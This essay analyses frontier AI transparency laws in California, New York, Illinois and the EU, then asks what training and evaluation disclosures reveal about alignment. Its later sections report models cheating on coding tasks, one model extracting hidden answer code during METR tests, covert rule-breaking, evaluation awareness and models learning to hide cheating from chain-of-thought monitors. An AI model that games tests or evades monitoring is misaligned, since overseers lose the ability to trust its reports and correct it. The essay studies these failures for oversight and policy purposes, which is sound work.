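SB 53 contains much more of the trust than of the verification. A state office reviews the incident reports it receives, employees can report violations, and the attorney general can sue. But the statute gives no agency the power to inspect a model, rerun a test or demand the results behind a summary. A lawsuit might bring such material out, though the attorney general would first need a reason to suspect something. Ziosi and colleagues accept that California will have to strengthen its capacity for evaluation, and describe the law as a first step. (Since working on the study, one of its writers has joined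 the state office that receives the reports, another has joined Anthropic, and an adviser has joined OpenAI. The people who understand these systems well enough to check them are few, and the companies want to hire them too.)

### What SB 53 requires

The law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations (individual calculations), including those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Anyone who has trained or begun training such a model is a frontier developer. Most of the duties apply only to large frontier developers, meaning those that, together with their affiliates, had revenues above $500 million in the previous year.

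Outsiders can't easily tell which developers SB 53 covers. CSIS cites estimates by Epoch AI, a research group, that put only three models above the law's computing threshold in May 2026: Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5. By those estimates, the law would cover xAI and OpenAI but not Anthropic or Google. The estimates may well be too low, because they depend on what companies reveal, and SB 53 does not require developers to publish their computing figures. The legislature seems to have recognized this problem, since it told the state's technology department to look for definitions that people other than the developer can verify when it conducts its required annual review.

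A large developer has to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must describe how the company approaches ten topics, which include:

- the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk
- the precautions it takes when a model reaches one
- its use of outside assessors
- the security of unreleased models
- the risks of internal use, including a model's circumventing oversight.

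The law requires the framework to cover these topics but lets the company decide what to commit to on each. A developer that breaks its own framework violates the law, which makes formerly voluntary promises enforceable but also gives developers a reason to promise little. The developer can also change its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. As the statute is worded, a company that had promised not to release any model that evaded its monitoring could apparently withdraw the promise, release such a model and publish its justification up to 30 days later.

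Every frontier developer must also publish a report when it releases a new or substantially modified model. The report must give the developer's website, a way to contact it, the release date, the model's languages and types of output, its intended uses and any restrictions on use. None of these items covers alignment. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, the extent of outsiders' involvement and the other steps they took under the framework. A developer can meet these requirements with a system card that contains the information.

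How much these disclosures reveal about alignment depends on the definition of catastrophic risk. The term covers a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also have given expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evaded its developer's or user's control. The last two can be failures of alignment. But a developer does not have to report that its model habitually deceives users or cheats on coding tasks unless the developer thinks this behavior could contribute to an incident on that scale.

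The law requires much less than Ball and Kokotajlo proposed. It does not require developers to announce new capabilities or publish a model specification, and it requires only a summary of risk assessments instead of the safety case they wanted. It protects employees who report dangers, but mainly those whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. These employees can report to the attorney general, a federal authority or a superior with the power to investigate. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to employees who use it.

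California requires developers to file two kinds of confidential report with its Office of Emergency Services. Large developers must send a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they specify. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident puts someone in imminent danger of death or serious injury, they must report it to an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Critical safety incidents include harm from a catastrophic risk, and theft or loss of control of a model that leads to injury or death. They also include cases where a model deceives its developer to subvert monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to elicit the deception and materially increases catastrophic risk.

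SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those that were reasonable and made in good faith. The ban matters for assurance, but the penalties are small. Only the attorney general can sue, and the maximum is $1 million per violation. That is less than one day's revenue for a company that takes in $500 million a year, and about 26 minutes' revenue for one that takes in $20 billion. Bad publicity might cost more than the fine. The penalty clause applies only to large developers, so the statute provides no fine for a smaller frontier developer that publishes a false report.

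### New York and Illinois

New York's and Illinois's laws copy most of this, including the thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million and the definition of catastrophic risk. Where they differ, they mostly make the disclosures faster or more useful to the state.

The final text of New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires a framework that "describes in detail" how the developer handles the ten topics. The words "in detail", which SB 53 lacks, may help a court reject a vague document. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of determining that it happened or having good reason to believe it did. Repeat violations can cost up to $3 million.

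New York's most important addition is probably a dedicated regulator. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a law firm's alert, describes a new office within the Department of Financial Services with the power to make rules. The statute lets this office consider extra reporting or publication requirements, such as information about what happened after an incident, so it could ask for more as the evidence changes without waiting for the legislature. From January 2027, large developers must also file a statement of their identity, ownership and contacts before they develop or operate a frontier model in the state, and pay a share of the office's costs. The office will publish a list of those that have filed, which at least lets outsiders see which companies accept that the law covers them. CSIS points out that the final act drops all the employee protections in its first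 version.

Illinois passed its law in July 2026. Registration starts in January 2027, and the duty to publish a framework and the country's first mandatory independent audits begin a year later, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The 72-hour deadline and the maximum penalties match New York's. National Law Review reports that developers can be fined for failing to obtain an audit. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* also requires large developers to provide their risk summaries in a machine-readable format, "to facilitate verification of model claims". This should make it easier to compare companies, though it doesn't ensure that the summaries are informative.

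### The European Union, South Korea and China

The EU's AI Act covers more models than the American laws do. According to CSIS, it places basic duties on developers of models trained with at least 10^23 operations and additional duties on developers of models trained with at least 10^25, a tenth of the American threshold. The European Commission's AI Office can also designate a smaller model for the additional duties. In May 2026, Epoch AI counted around fifteen models between 10^25 and 10^26 operations, all of which the additional European duties would cover and the American laws would not.

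All these developers must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the content they trained on, with some exceptions for open models. At the higher level they must also evaluate their models, assess and reduce risks, secure the models and report serious incidents. Annex XI of the act lists what the documentation must contain, including the computation used in training and, for the higher level, details of evaluations, adversarial testing and any "model adaptations, including alignment and fine-tuning". This requires information about alignment more directly than anything in the three state laws does. But developers give the documentation to the AI Office or national authorities on request, and the public does not see it.

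The act gives little detail on how to carry out these duties, but a Code of Practice, which companies may choose to sign, provides more. Signatories write a safety framework and a report on each model and send them to the AI Office. They publish summaries only when necessary to assess or reduce the risks. They must also use outside evaluators unless the model is similar to one already considered safe or they cannot find anyone qualified. CSIS reports that companies thought this went beyond the act, while Yoshua Bengio, who chaired the working group on risk mitigation, insisted that companies should not "grade their own homework". Deadlines for reporting incidents range from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to fifteen days for harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The Code also covers risks that the American laws leave out, such as large-scale manipulation.

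The duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2026. It can now demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through experts it appoints, and order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model. It can also fine a developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The law therefore gives the Commission powers of verification that California lacks, but it is too early to tell how the Commission will use them.

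Developers in South Korea and China report chiefly to the state. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires developers of models above a computing threshold to assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life and to submit the results to the science ministry. The largest fine is 30 million won, roughly $20,000. China's Interim Measures for generative AI, from 2023, require providers of services that could influence public opinion to undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms with the authorities. The measures also require output to uphold "core socialist values". Chinese authorities therefore learn whether a model behaves as they intend, which may differ from what its users intend.

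The table compares the four regimes for which the duties are most detailed.

| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, mostly 2028 | August 2025, enforceable from August 2026 |
| Who has the heaviest duties | Developers above 10^26 operations and $500 million revenue | Same | Same | Developers of models above 10^25 operations, or designated |
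| What they publish | Framework, report on each model | Same, with a detailed framework | Same, plus redacted audit report | Summary of training content; some summaries under the Code |
| What they file in confidence | Incidents, risks of internal use | Same | Same | Technical documentation, incidents; framework and model reports under the Code |
| Deadline for incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the Code |
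| Enforcer | Attorney general | Attorney general, new state office | Attorney general, emergency agency | Commission |
| Maximum fine | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of turnover or €15 million |

The 24-hour deadline for imminent danger also applies in all three states. New York's office and Illinois's agency can fine developers only for registration violations, at $1,000 a day plus unpaid fees.

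### Federal agreements and bills

The United States has no federal law of this kind. It has relied on voluntary arrangements, some of which give the federal government deeper access than the states have. CSIS describes an executive order of June 2026, under which participating companies let the government examine models before release. The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation has agreements to evaluate unreleased models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI. These arrangements go beyond disclosure because the government can run its own tests, but companies can decline to take part, and the public has no right to the results. The White House Accord of September 2026 is also voluntary, as are the commitments made in Seoul, which 20 companies had signed by CSIS's count.

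The government has also intervened without any published standard. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) recounts that in June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models, and that the White House reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit a release. Both restrictions ended within weeks, after informal negotiations. The paper cites the legal scholars Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman, who consider such "presidential regulation" less transparent, accountable and stable than statutes. Rival developers cannot learn from an informal negotiation what the problem was or what would have been safe enough.

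Some members of Congress want mandatory disclosure to the federal government. *Democrats and Republicans Both Want To Regulate AI* (2026), a critical survey in the libertarian magazine Reason, describes the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, sponsored by the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal. The bill would require developers to give the Energy Department detailed information about a frontier model before deploying it. The department would then judge whether "adverse scenarios" were likely and, according to Reason, could nationalise the technology if they were. Reason argues that people will be less willing to advance the technology if the government can take over a company whose product is too good. The bill could also undermine disclosure, because a developer that expects to lose its model if it reports a danger has a strong motive not to look for one.

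The October 2026 proposal by Americans for Responsible Innovation is closer to the state laws. DiMolfetta reports that it would give the federal government more information about AI's role in developing new models, at a time when a task force under Jay Clayton was shaping the government's relationship with developers. The states already receive summaries of the risks of internal use, but a company could comply fully with their laws without telling anyone how much of its research its models do, unless it had identified a catastrophic risk in that use. The proposal would help fill that gap, and the information would be useful to anyone trying to find out whether one misaligned model was helping to train the next.

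### What the public, rivals and regulators cannot see

Public reports, confidential filings and redacted documents each leave somebody uninformed.

| Information | Who receives it | What stays hidden, and from whom |
|---|---|---|
| Published framework and model report | Everyone | The full results behind the summaries, from everyone outside the company |
| Redacted passages | Nobody by default; an Illinois auditor from 2028 | The passage itself, from the public, rivals and usually the state |
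| Incident report | State agency, which may share it within government | The incident and the company's name, from the public and rivals |
| Summary of internal-use risks | Agency staff with a need to know | Everything, from the public and rivals; the full assessment, from the agency |
| Employee's report in California | Attorney general, federal authority or a superior | Everything but annual totals, from the public |
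| EU technical documentation | AI Office and national authorities, on request | Most of it, from the public and rivals |

In all three states, a developer may redact information from the documents it publishes when necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. This lets developers publish documents they would otherwise want to keep secret. The developer must describe the kind of information it removed and why, as far as those same concerns allow, and keep the original for five years. No agency approves redactions in advance. If a framework said "we will not deploy a model that [redacted]", readers would know that a limit existed but couldn't tell whether the company had observed it. In California, even the state would have to find a way to obtain the original to check.

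The state learns more from confidential filings, but everyone else learns almost nothing from them. Incident reports and summaries of internal-use risk are exempt from public records laws. The public instead gets an annual report with anonymised totals, starting in January 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. If California's report showed that two models had deceived their developers to escape monitoring, policymakers would have evidence for stricter rules. But customers would not know which companies to avoid, and rivals could not check their own training for the same fault. A careful developer might even trust its rivals less, knowing that two of them had a serious problem but not which two.

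Confidential filing therefore supports policymaking much better than it supports learning, assurance or pressure from customers. This is partly because of how the filing systems are designed. Without naming anyone, an agency could describe how a failure happened and how the developer fixed it, as long as this would not compromise security or trade secrets. The three statutes allow this but do not require it, and New York's office could make rules about it.

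### Objections and replies

Companies worry that disclosure will reveal trade secrets. A developer's training methods are among its most valuable assets, and some methods that make a model better aligned also make it a better product. The laws allow companies to redact information and mostly require only summaries. This largely addresses the companies' concern, but the information a developer is entitled to withhold may be exactly what would help a rival align its model. A regulator could compare redactions across companies and challenge a company that removed far more than the others, but it would need to see the redacted material to do this well.

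Disclosure could also help criminals or hostile states. Frameworks have to cover the protection of unreleased models, and a detailed account would help anyone trying to steal one. People could also learn which model to use from a report that it gives expert help with pathogens. The exceptions for cybersecurity and public safety exist because of these risks, which are good reasons not to publish everything but much weaker reasons to keep the information from a regulator. Filing it with the state does create another target, since one office would hold descriptions of the most dangerous failures at several companies. The statutes require agencies to restrict access to reports on internal use, and California's legislature justified the exemption from public records by saying that disclosure could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident.

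Compliance costs look modest for the companies covered. The laws accept existing system cards, and the California legislature found that the major developers already published frameworks voluntarily. Latham & Watkins expect that a company that complies in California and New York will not need to spend significantly more on Illinois until the audits approach. The $500 million threshold exempts start-ups from the heaviest duties. But if compliance costs little because companies already do most of what the laws require, the laws will not change those companies' behaviour much. The effect should be larger on developers that previously published little.

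The objection with the most political force is that states will impose conflicting rules. UC Davis Graduate School of Management's *Trump's Proposed National AI Framework Faces Uphill Battle* describes the president's argument that 50 different sets of rules would make compliance harder, particularly for start-ups. His executive order of December 2025 created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In March 2026 the White House published a framework for a federal law that would override them. But Hayden (2026) notes in *Patchwork or Consensus?* that two earlier attempts in Congress to override state laws had failed.

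The three states' laws on frontier models so far give this objection little support. Gluck's *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act* (2026) finds that late amendments brought New York's act closer to California's, though some differences remain. Dunne (2026) reads the three laws as a set that seems deliberately coordinated, with shared definitions, in which California supplies the transparency rules, New York an oversight office and Illinois the audits. Where deadlines differ, a developer can satisfy all three laws by meeting the strictest one. Each state can also accept a federal standard for incident reports in place of its own if the federal one is at least equivalent. The objection could become stronger if New York's office starts writing detailed rules or a fourth state chooses different definitions.

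A single federal law could improve on the state laws by giving one agency both the reports and the power to check them. Newsom defended SB 53 as a model for other states "in the absence of a comprehensive federal framework", in a statement that the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* quotes. But if Congress overrode the state laws without putting anything comparable in their place, the main binding duties on American frontier developers to disclose how they manage catastrophic risks would come from the European Union, where most of what they disclosed would be confidential.

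## What disclosures about training and evaluation can show

A regulator who received every document a developer had would still need to work out what those documents implied about the model. Descriptions of training are mostly weak evidence of alignment, because nobody can yet predict from a model's training inputs and methods how it will behave. Test results measure behaviour directly, but they cover only the situations the developer thought of, and they mean little if the model behaves differently in other situations.

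### Training data and computation

The training section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has one sentence about data, which states that the company used diverse datasets and filtered them, partly to reduce personal information. A fuller summary of the data would reveal more about what the model knows than about how it behaves. For example, if a developer removed papers on engineering pathogens, the model probably knows less about how to make them. Whether it stays within its instructions when nobody is checking depends much more on post-training.

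Information about where the training data came from could be more useful. According to *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, OpenAI sometimes trains models on the output of earlier ones, and the later models may inherit their flaws. If developers published which earlier models' output they used to train each model, researchers who found one model concealing its mistakes would know which later models to examine for the same fault.

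Readers also need to know whether the training data included a test's questions. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, which measures how well a model turns known software vulnerabilities into working attacks. The company worried that this material was in Astra's training data, so it built a new test from 20 serious vulnerabilities disclosed more recently. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, which makes it less likely that memorization explains the first score. Alignment tests have the same problem. A model trained on a hundred stories about an assistant with access to somebody's bank account may behave well in another such story and still misuse its access to a hospital's records.

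The amount of computation used for reinforcement learning reveals more about a model's alignment than the total amount, which reveals little. This is because the longer a model trains on a slightly faulty reward, the more the fault can change it. But the reinforcement learning figure is commercially sensitive, and leaving it out can make other disclosures hard to interpret.

### Model specifications

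A published specification helps people recognise behaviour that the developer did not intend, as Ball and Kokotajlo argued, but it does not show how often such behaviour occurs.

Rhodes and Singer (2026), in *BMMS*, measured how far models' behaviour departs from their developers' specifications. They extracted rules from OpenAI's Model Spec and from the constitution that Anthropic publishes for Claude, and kept those that a model could obey or break in a single response. For each rule they wrote four prompts: a direct request, a scenario, a borderline case and an adversarial one. Another model, Claude Opus 4.5, judged the answers. GPT-4o broke OpenAI's hard constraints, which are rules expressed with words such as "must", in 58 of 160 tests (36.2 per cent). Claude Haiku 4.5 broke Anthropic's in none of 88 tests, and a Claude Sonnet model did so in 3 of 87. GPT-4o broke 70.7 per cent of OpenAI's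 hard constraints at least once.

These figures do not show that Anthropic's models are that much better aligned than OpenAI's. The version of GPT-4o tested is sixteen months older than the version of OpenAI's specification. GPT-5.5, which is four months newer than the specification, broke 31.7 per cent of the hard constraints in a smaller set of tests, against 41.5 per cent for GPT-4o. Anthropic's document also seems easier to obey. Every model, including Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, scored higher on it than on OpenAI's, and the two Claude models broke OpenAI's hard constraints in about 19 per cent of tests.

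The violation rate also depended on which model judged the answers. When models from Google and OpenAI judged a sample of the same answers, GPT-4o's rate was 22.5 per cent under one and 42.5 per cent under the other, compared with 35 per cent under the original judge. The ranking of the tested models hardly changed. Rhodes and Singer also found that their extraction tended to drop qualifications from rules, which makes violations look more common than they are.

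One study of three models from two companies found that, after adjusting for the difficulty of the documents, no model obeyed its own developer's specification detectably better than the other company's. An outsider may therefore learn little from a company's specification about how its models differ from others. *SpecEval* (2025) reports a gap of nearly 20 per cent between developers in how consistently their models satisfied their own guidelines, even when the developer's own model judged them.

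Neither study would have been possible if the companies had kept their specifications secret, and this is the best argument for publishing them. Outsiders get a standard that the developer wrote and can't easily dismiss as unfair. Laws are a poor substitute because they mostly tell companies what to do, rather than models. Rhodes and Singer could test 68 per cent of the rules in the two companies' documents this way, but only about 32 per cent of those in the AI transparency laws they examined. However, a company that disliked the results could write vaguer rules next time.

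### Whether graders saw the model's reasoning

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) explains that monitoring a model's chain of thought can be far more effective than monitoring only its actions and answers. For example, a model may write that it is going to fake a result before it does so. But a clean chain of thought is weaker evidence of good behavior if training rewarded the model for keeping it clean.

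The rewards in reinforcement learning come from a grader, often another model, that scores each attempt at a task. Suppose a coding model sometimes writes in its reasoning, "I can't fix this bug, so I'll make the test pass anyway", and then does so. If the grader sees only the code and misses the cheating, training rewards the cheating but has no direct effect on whether the model writes about it. If the grader also sees the reasoning, it will probably give the attempt a low score. The model can then earn a higher score by not cheating, or by cheating without writing about it. After enough training of this kind, a chain of thought that doesn't mention cheating could come from a model that does either.

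As an invented example, suppose an outsider thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a model has a habit of cheating, and that a cheating model would reveal the habit in its chain of thought 80 per cent of the time. If the chains of thought are clean, the probability of a cheating habit falls to about 2 per cent. Now suppose that graders saw the reasoning and a cheating model would reveal the habit only 10 per cent of the time. The same clean record then lowers the probability only to about 9 per cent.

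Both OpenAI and Anthropic have disclosed that they accidentally exposed their models' reasoning to graders. The forum post *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* collects Anthropic's admissions. In a risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic said that a technical error had exposed about 8 per cent of chains of thought to the reward function. The error also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. An earlier, separate error affected a much smaller share of Opus 4.6's training, near the end. A comment under the post quotes a later Anthropic system card that gives a figure of 7.8 per cent for Opus 4.7.

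A stated policy would not have revealed any of this. The change log of Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.5, an earlier model, refers to a "practice of refraining from training on the model's chain of thought". Simple checks can find some of these errors. The post suggests inspecting 100 random samples of what the graders receive. If 8 per cent of samples include the reasoning, the probability of finding at least one of them is above 99.9 per cent. The same inspection would have missed the smaller error, which affected fewer than 1 in 10,000 samples, about 99 times out of 100.

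It is unclear how much harm the larger error did. Anthropic said the error was confined to office tasks, computer use and a small set of scientific and technical problems. One commenter argued that the reasoning would not have affected scores on these tasks, since only completing them matters. Another replied that a grader might still penalise a model for writing that it intended to cheat. Outsiders can't settle this without knowing the graders' instructions.

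OpenAI found the errors itself, using a system it built to scan past training runs. According to Redwood Research, the affected grader, which could see the model's reasoning, scored 1.5 per cent of attempts in the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI argued that the damage was small because seeing the reasoning had no easily measurable effect on the grader's scores, and because its measure of how well the model can be monitored stayed fairly constant. It also repeated the training of a smaller model, GPT-5.4 Instant, without finding a difference.

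Redwood's reviewer thought this evidence removed about 80 per cent of the extra concern. The rest comes from effects too rare for the measurements to detect. If the model mentioned a desire for power in 0.1 per cent of the affected attempts, and the grader marked it down each time, this would happen in only 15 of every million attempts overall, far too few to change the average score. But OpenAI may do so much reinforcement learning that even a tiny fraction of it exceeds the amount used in almost all published research on the question. Outsiders cannot check, because OpenAI does not disclose how much it does. The reviewer thought there was perhaps a 3 per cent chance that the error had taught the models to stop mentioning such goals.

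The reviewer found the disclosure very reasonable if one gives OpenAI the benefit of the doubt about what it left out, but "absolutely not convincing" if one assumes that the company selected evidence to reassure people. The disclosure became more informative after OpenAI added answers to the reviewer's most important questions.

A model's reasoning may be unreliable even if its developer truthfully states that no grader ever saw it. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) explains that a developer who reads chains of thought to find and fix flaws in its training tasks may catch only the cheating that the model writes about. Over many rounds, this would select for models that cheat without mentioning it. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) adds that badly specified rewards can have a similar effect, and that a model may carry over habits from its graded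 answers to its ungraded reasoning, since it writes both.

Training on a model's reasoning is not always bad. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) argues that developers should train models to write more informative chains of thought, and reports that this substantially restored monitorability in models that had lost it. It is therefore not very useful for a developer to disclose only whether it trained on the reasoning. Readers need to know what the grader saw and rewarded, how much of the training this affected, and how easily people could monitor the model before and afterwards.

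### What readers need to know about a test

In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose a standard for reporting tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. They developed its 28 criteria after consulting 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies. The standard covers only the quality of the reporting. A developer could meet every criterion by clearly describing a bad test, so meeting them does not show that the model is safe.

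Several of the criteria concern elicitation, the effort testers make to get a model's best performance. In one of McCaslin and colleagues' invented examples, a model scores 47.3 per cent under standard conditions but 63.7 per cent when testers give it additional software, allow it more time and keep the best of five answers. In another, a score below 60 per cent counts as strong evidence that a model lacks a dangerous ability. If both examples described the same test, the developer could get a score on either side of that threshold for the same model by choosing how much effort to put into elicitation.

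The standard also calls for developers to state their threshold and whether they set it before seeing the results. Without this disclosure, a developer whose model scores 59 per cent could set the threshold at 60 and present it as the original one. The standard also calls for the number of questions and a measure of uncertainty. For example, Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 included a private test of bioweapons knowledge with only 33 questions. With so few questions, a score of 50 per cent has a margin of error of about plus or minus 17 percentage points.

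In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied the standard to three of the most detailed reports from spring 2025 and showed how omissions can mislead readers. OpenAI reported that its o3 model and the older o1 both scored 59 per cent on a virology test, suggesting no progress. But OpenAI had asked for a single correct answer to each question. When the test's designers asked the models to select all the correct answers, o3 scored 44 per cent and o1 scored 35.

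Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model with earlier Gemini models but not with people. Reed and colleagues added the scores of human experts, and it turned out that the model had beaten them on three of the six tests and may have matched them on the other three. (On one test the experts had faced a harder version.)

Seven criteria were not met in any of the three reports. No report included a sample question, full details of elicitation, or a statement of what result would have changed the developer's conclusion. Each of the other 16 applicable criteria was fully or partly met by at least one report, so the companies could improve considerably by copying each other.

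The STREAM checklist does not cover whether the test overlapped with the training data or who ran it, and readers need to know both. ExploitBench shows that overlap can make a perfect score hard to interpret. Publishing a whole test would let others check it but might put the questions into the next model's training data, so Reed and colleagues suggest publishing at least one example. Who ran the test matters because a developer that tests its own model can choose when to stop and which results to report.

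McCaslin and colleagues think the standard would be fairly easy to extend to other dangerous capabilities. Alignment tests would need a larger change. The main worry in a capability test is that the model could do more than it did, but in an alignment test it is that the model behaved better than it would in ordinary use. A report on an alignment test should therefore describe how realistic the situations were, how closely they resembled the model's training, and how often the model seemed to detect that it was being tested.

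### Results and judgements in Astra's system card

OpenAI's system card for Astra contains both measurements and conclusions that the company draws from them. The table separates some examples.

| Statement in the card | Kind of statement | What a reader still has to assume |
|---|---|---|
| Resistance to indirect prompt injection rose from 96.23% to 99.79% | Measurement | Real attacks resemble those of OpenAI's automated attacker |
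| Astra received about half as many serious flags as Sol in more than 54,000 simulated coding tasks | Measurement | The monitor is equally good at catching both models |
| Robustness to new attackers is "promising evidence" that it generalises | Judgement | The new attackers differ enough from those used in training |
| Astra is "better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol" | Judgement | The tests cover the behaviour that matters |

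A prompt injection is an instruction that an attacker hides in material such as a web page, hoping that a model will obey it. In the first row, the failure rate fell from 3.77 to 0.21 per cent, a factor of about 18. But attackers can keep trying. If each attempt independently had a 0.21 per cent chance of success, someone who made 1,000 attempts would have an 88 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. The same measurement can therefore support the judgements that Astra is much safer than its predecessor and that it isn't safe enough for some jobs.

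The comparison between models also needs care, because OpenAI used one set of adversarial prompts designed to defeat earlier models, and it acknowledges that those models were bound to do worse on them. To make the test a fairer measure of how Astra handles new attacks, OpenAI took half of the prompts from an attacker it had not used in training Astra.

The judgement that Astra is better aligned is plausible, but the measurements are not enough to establish it. One reason is that Astra has more control over its chain of thought. The trade site Forkast reports a score of 60.9 per cent for this control, up from Sol's 16.1. If the monitor in the simulated tasks relied on the chain of thought, some of the fall in flags could be due to Astra revealing less rather than misbehaving less.

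OpenAI has revised the card several times. Six days after the release, it clarified which alignment tests it had built after training, and added that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". Later in September, it corrected some results on a health test that it had configured wrongly. These changes made the card more informative, but anyone who decided to use Astra on the day of release did so without them.

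Anthropic also mixes measurements with judgements. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes the alignment risk from another Anthropic model, Fable 5, as "very low". Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 uses the same words but adds that the risk is higher than for previous Sonnet models. Readers who agree on every test result may still disagree about whether a risk is very low, and developers have a commercial reason to choose the more favourable description.

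### What a perfect score can prove

Suppose a developer runs 1,000 independent tests and the model passes all of them. If its true failure rate is *p*, the probability of this result is (1 − *p*)^1000. This probability is below 5 per cent if *p* is above about 0.3 per cent, so 0.3 per cent is the usual 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate. But a model with a 0.3 per cent failure rate would still fail about 30,000 times in 10 million uses, and a popular model could reach that many uses very quickly.

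If a model passes every test, the upper bound on its failure rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of tests. Showing that a model fails less than once in a million uses would take about 3 million tests with no failures. A developer would struggle to create so many realistic situations in which the model could do something seriously wrong.

The bound also assumes that the tests are independent. Rhodes and Singer's 88 tests of Claude Haiku give a bound of about 3.3 per cent if all are independent. But they covered only 22 rules, with four prompts each. If a model that follows a rule once always follows it, there are only 22 independent tests, and the bound rises to about 13 per cent. A system card that reports 1,000 tests should therefore also give the number of different situations they cover.

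Evaluation awareness can weaken the evidence far more. Suppose that a model recognises 90 per cent of tests and always behaves well in those, and that in real use it never thinks it is being tested. Only one test in ten could then reveal a failure, so if the model fails in real use with probability *p*, it fails a randomly chosen test with probability 0.1*p*. A perfect score on 1,000 tests shows that 0.1*p* is at most about 0.3 per cent, so *p* could be as high as about 3 per cent, which would mean 300,000 failures in 10 million uses. If the model recognised 99 per cent of tests, the upper bound on *p* would rise to about 30 per cent.

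Recognising a test matters only if the model then behaves differently. If the model recognised 90 per cent of tests but this only halved its failure rate in them, the bound would be about 0.54 per cent, not much worse than the original 0.3 per cent. OpenAI makes a related distinction in Astra's card, and readers need figures for both categories. "Metagaming" is any reasoning about how graders or monitors will treat the model, and "oversight gaming" covers cases in which the model acts on that reasoning in a way that undermines what the test was supposed to measure.

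There is evidence that awareness of being tested changes a model's behaviour. In September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI reported training o3 not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule. The rate of covert actions in tests fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent. However, the model's reasoning often showed awareness of being tested, and the researchers found that this awareness made covert actions less common. Some of the apparent improvement may therefore disappear outside tests.

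The problem persists in more recent models. Anthropic found in June 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more often than its predecessors. In its system card for Mythos 5, Anthropic describes that model's evaluation awareness as "significant, and not always verbalized". METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, also saw substantial evaluation awareness in GPT-5.6 Sol.

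Readers cannot use these findings to work out what number should replace 90 per cent in the calculation. Researchers usually measure a model's awareness of being tested by looking for it in the chain of thought, but a model can recognise a test without saying so. Anthropic acknowledged in its card for Opus 4.6 that this confounds the measurement, in a passage that the blogger thezvi quotes in *Claude Opus 4.6*. Graders that see a model's reasoning may make this worse, because the model can learn not to mention tests, just as it can learn not to mention cheating. It is therefore better to treat the measured rate as a minimum.

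### When full reporting leaves a result unsettled

A test result can be ambiguous even when the tester reports everything a reader could reasonably ask for. METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The model cheated at a higher rate than any public model METR had tested in the same way. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways.

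| How METR counts cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all, discarding those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range that METR considers reliable |

More disclosure would not show which figure is right, because each method has a different flaw. Counting cheating as failure may understate what the model can do, since it might have solved some tasks honestly if it had tried. Counting it as success credits the model with completing long projects when it may only have found the answers. Discarding the attempts avoids both mistakes, but it leaves METR with no data on several informative long tasks, and the upper end of the resulting interval is more than five years of full-time work. Long tasks were already scarce, with only five of METR's 228 tasks taking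 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder.

METR does not consider any of the three figures robust. It still concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research, but relied on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and on the general trend in AI capabilities. Another organisation could reasonably be less confident after reading the same report.

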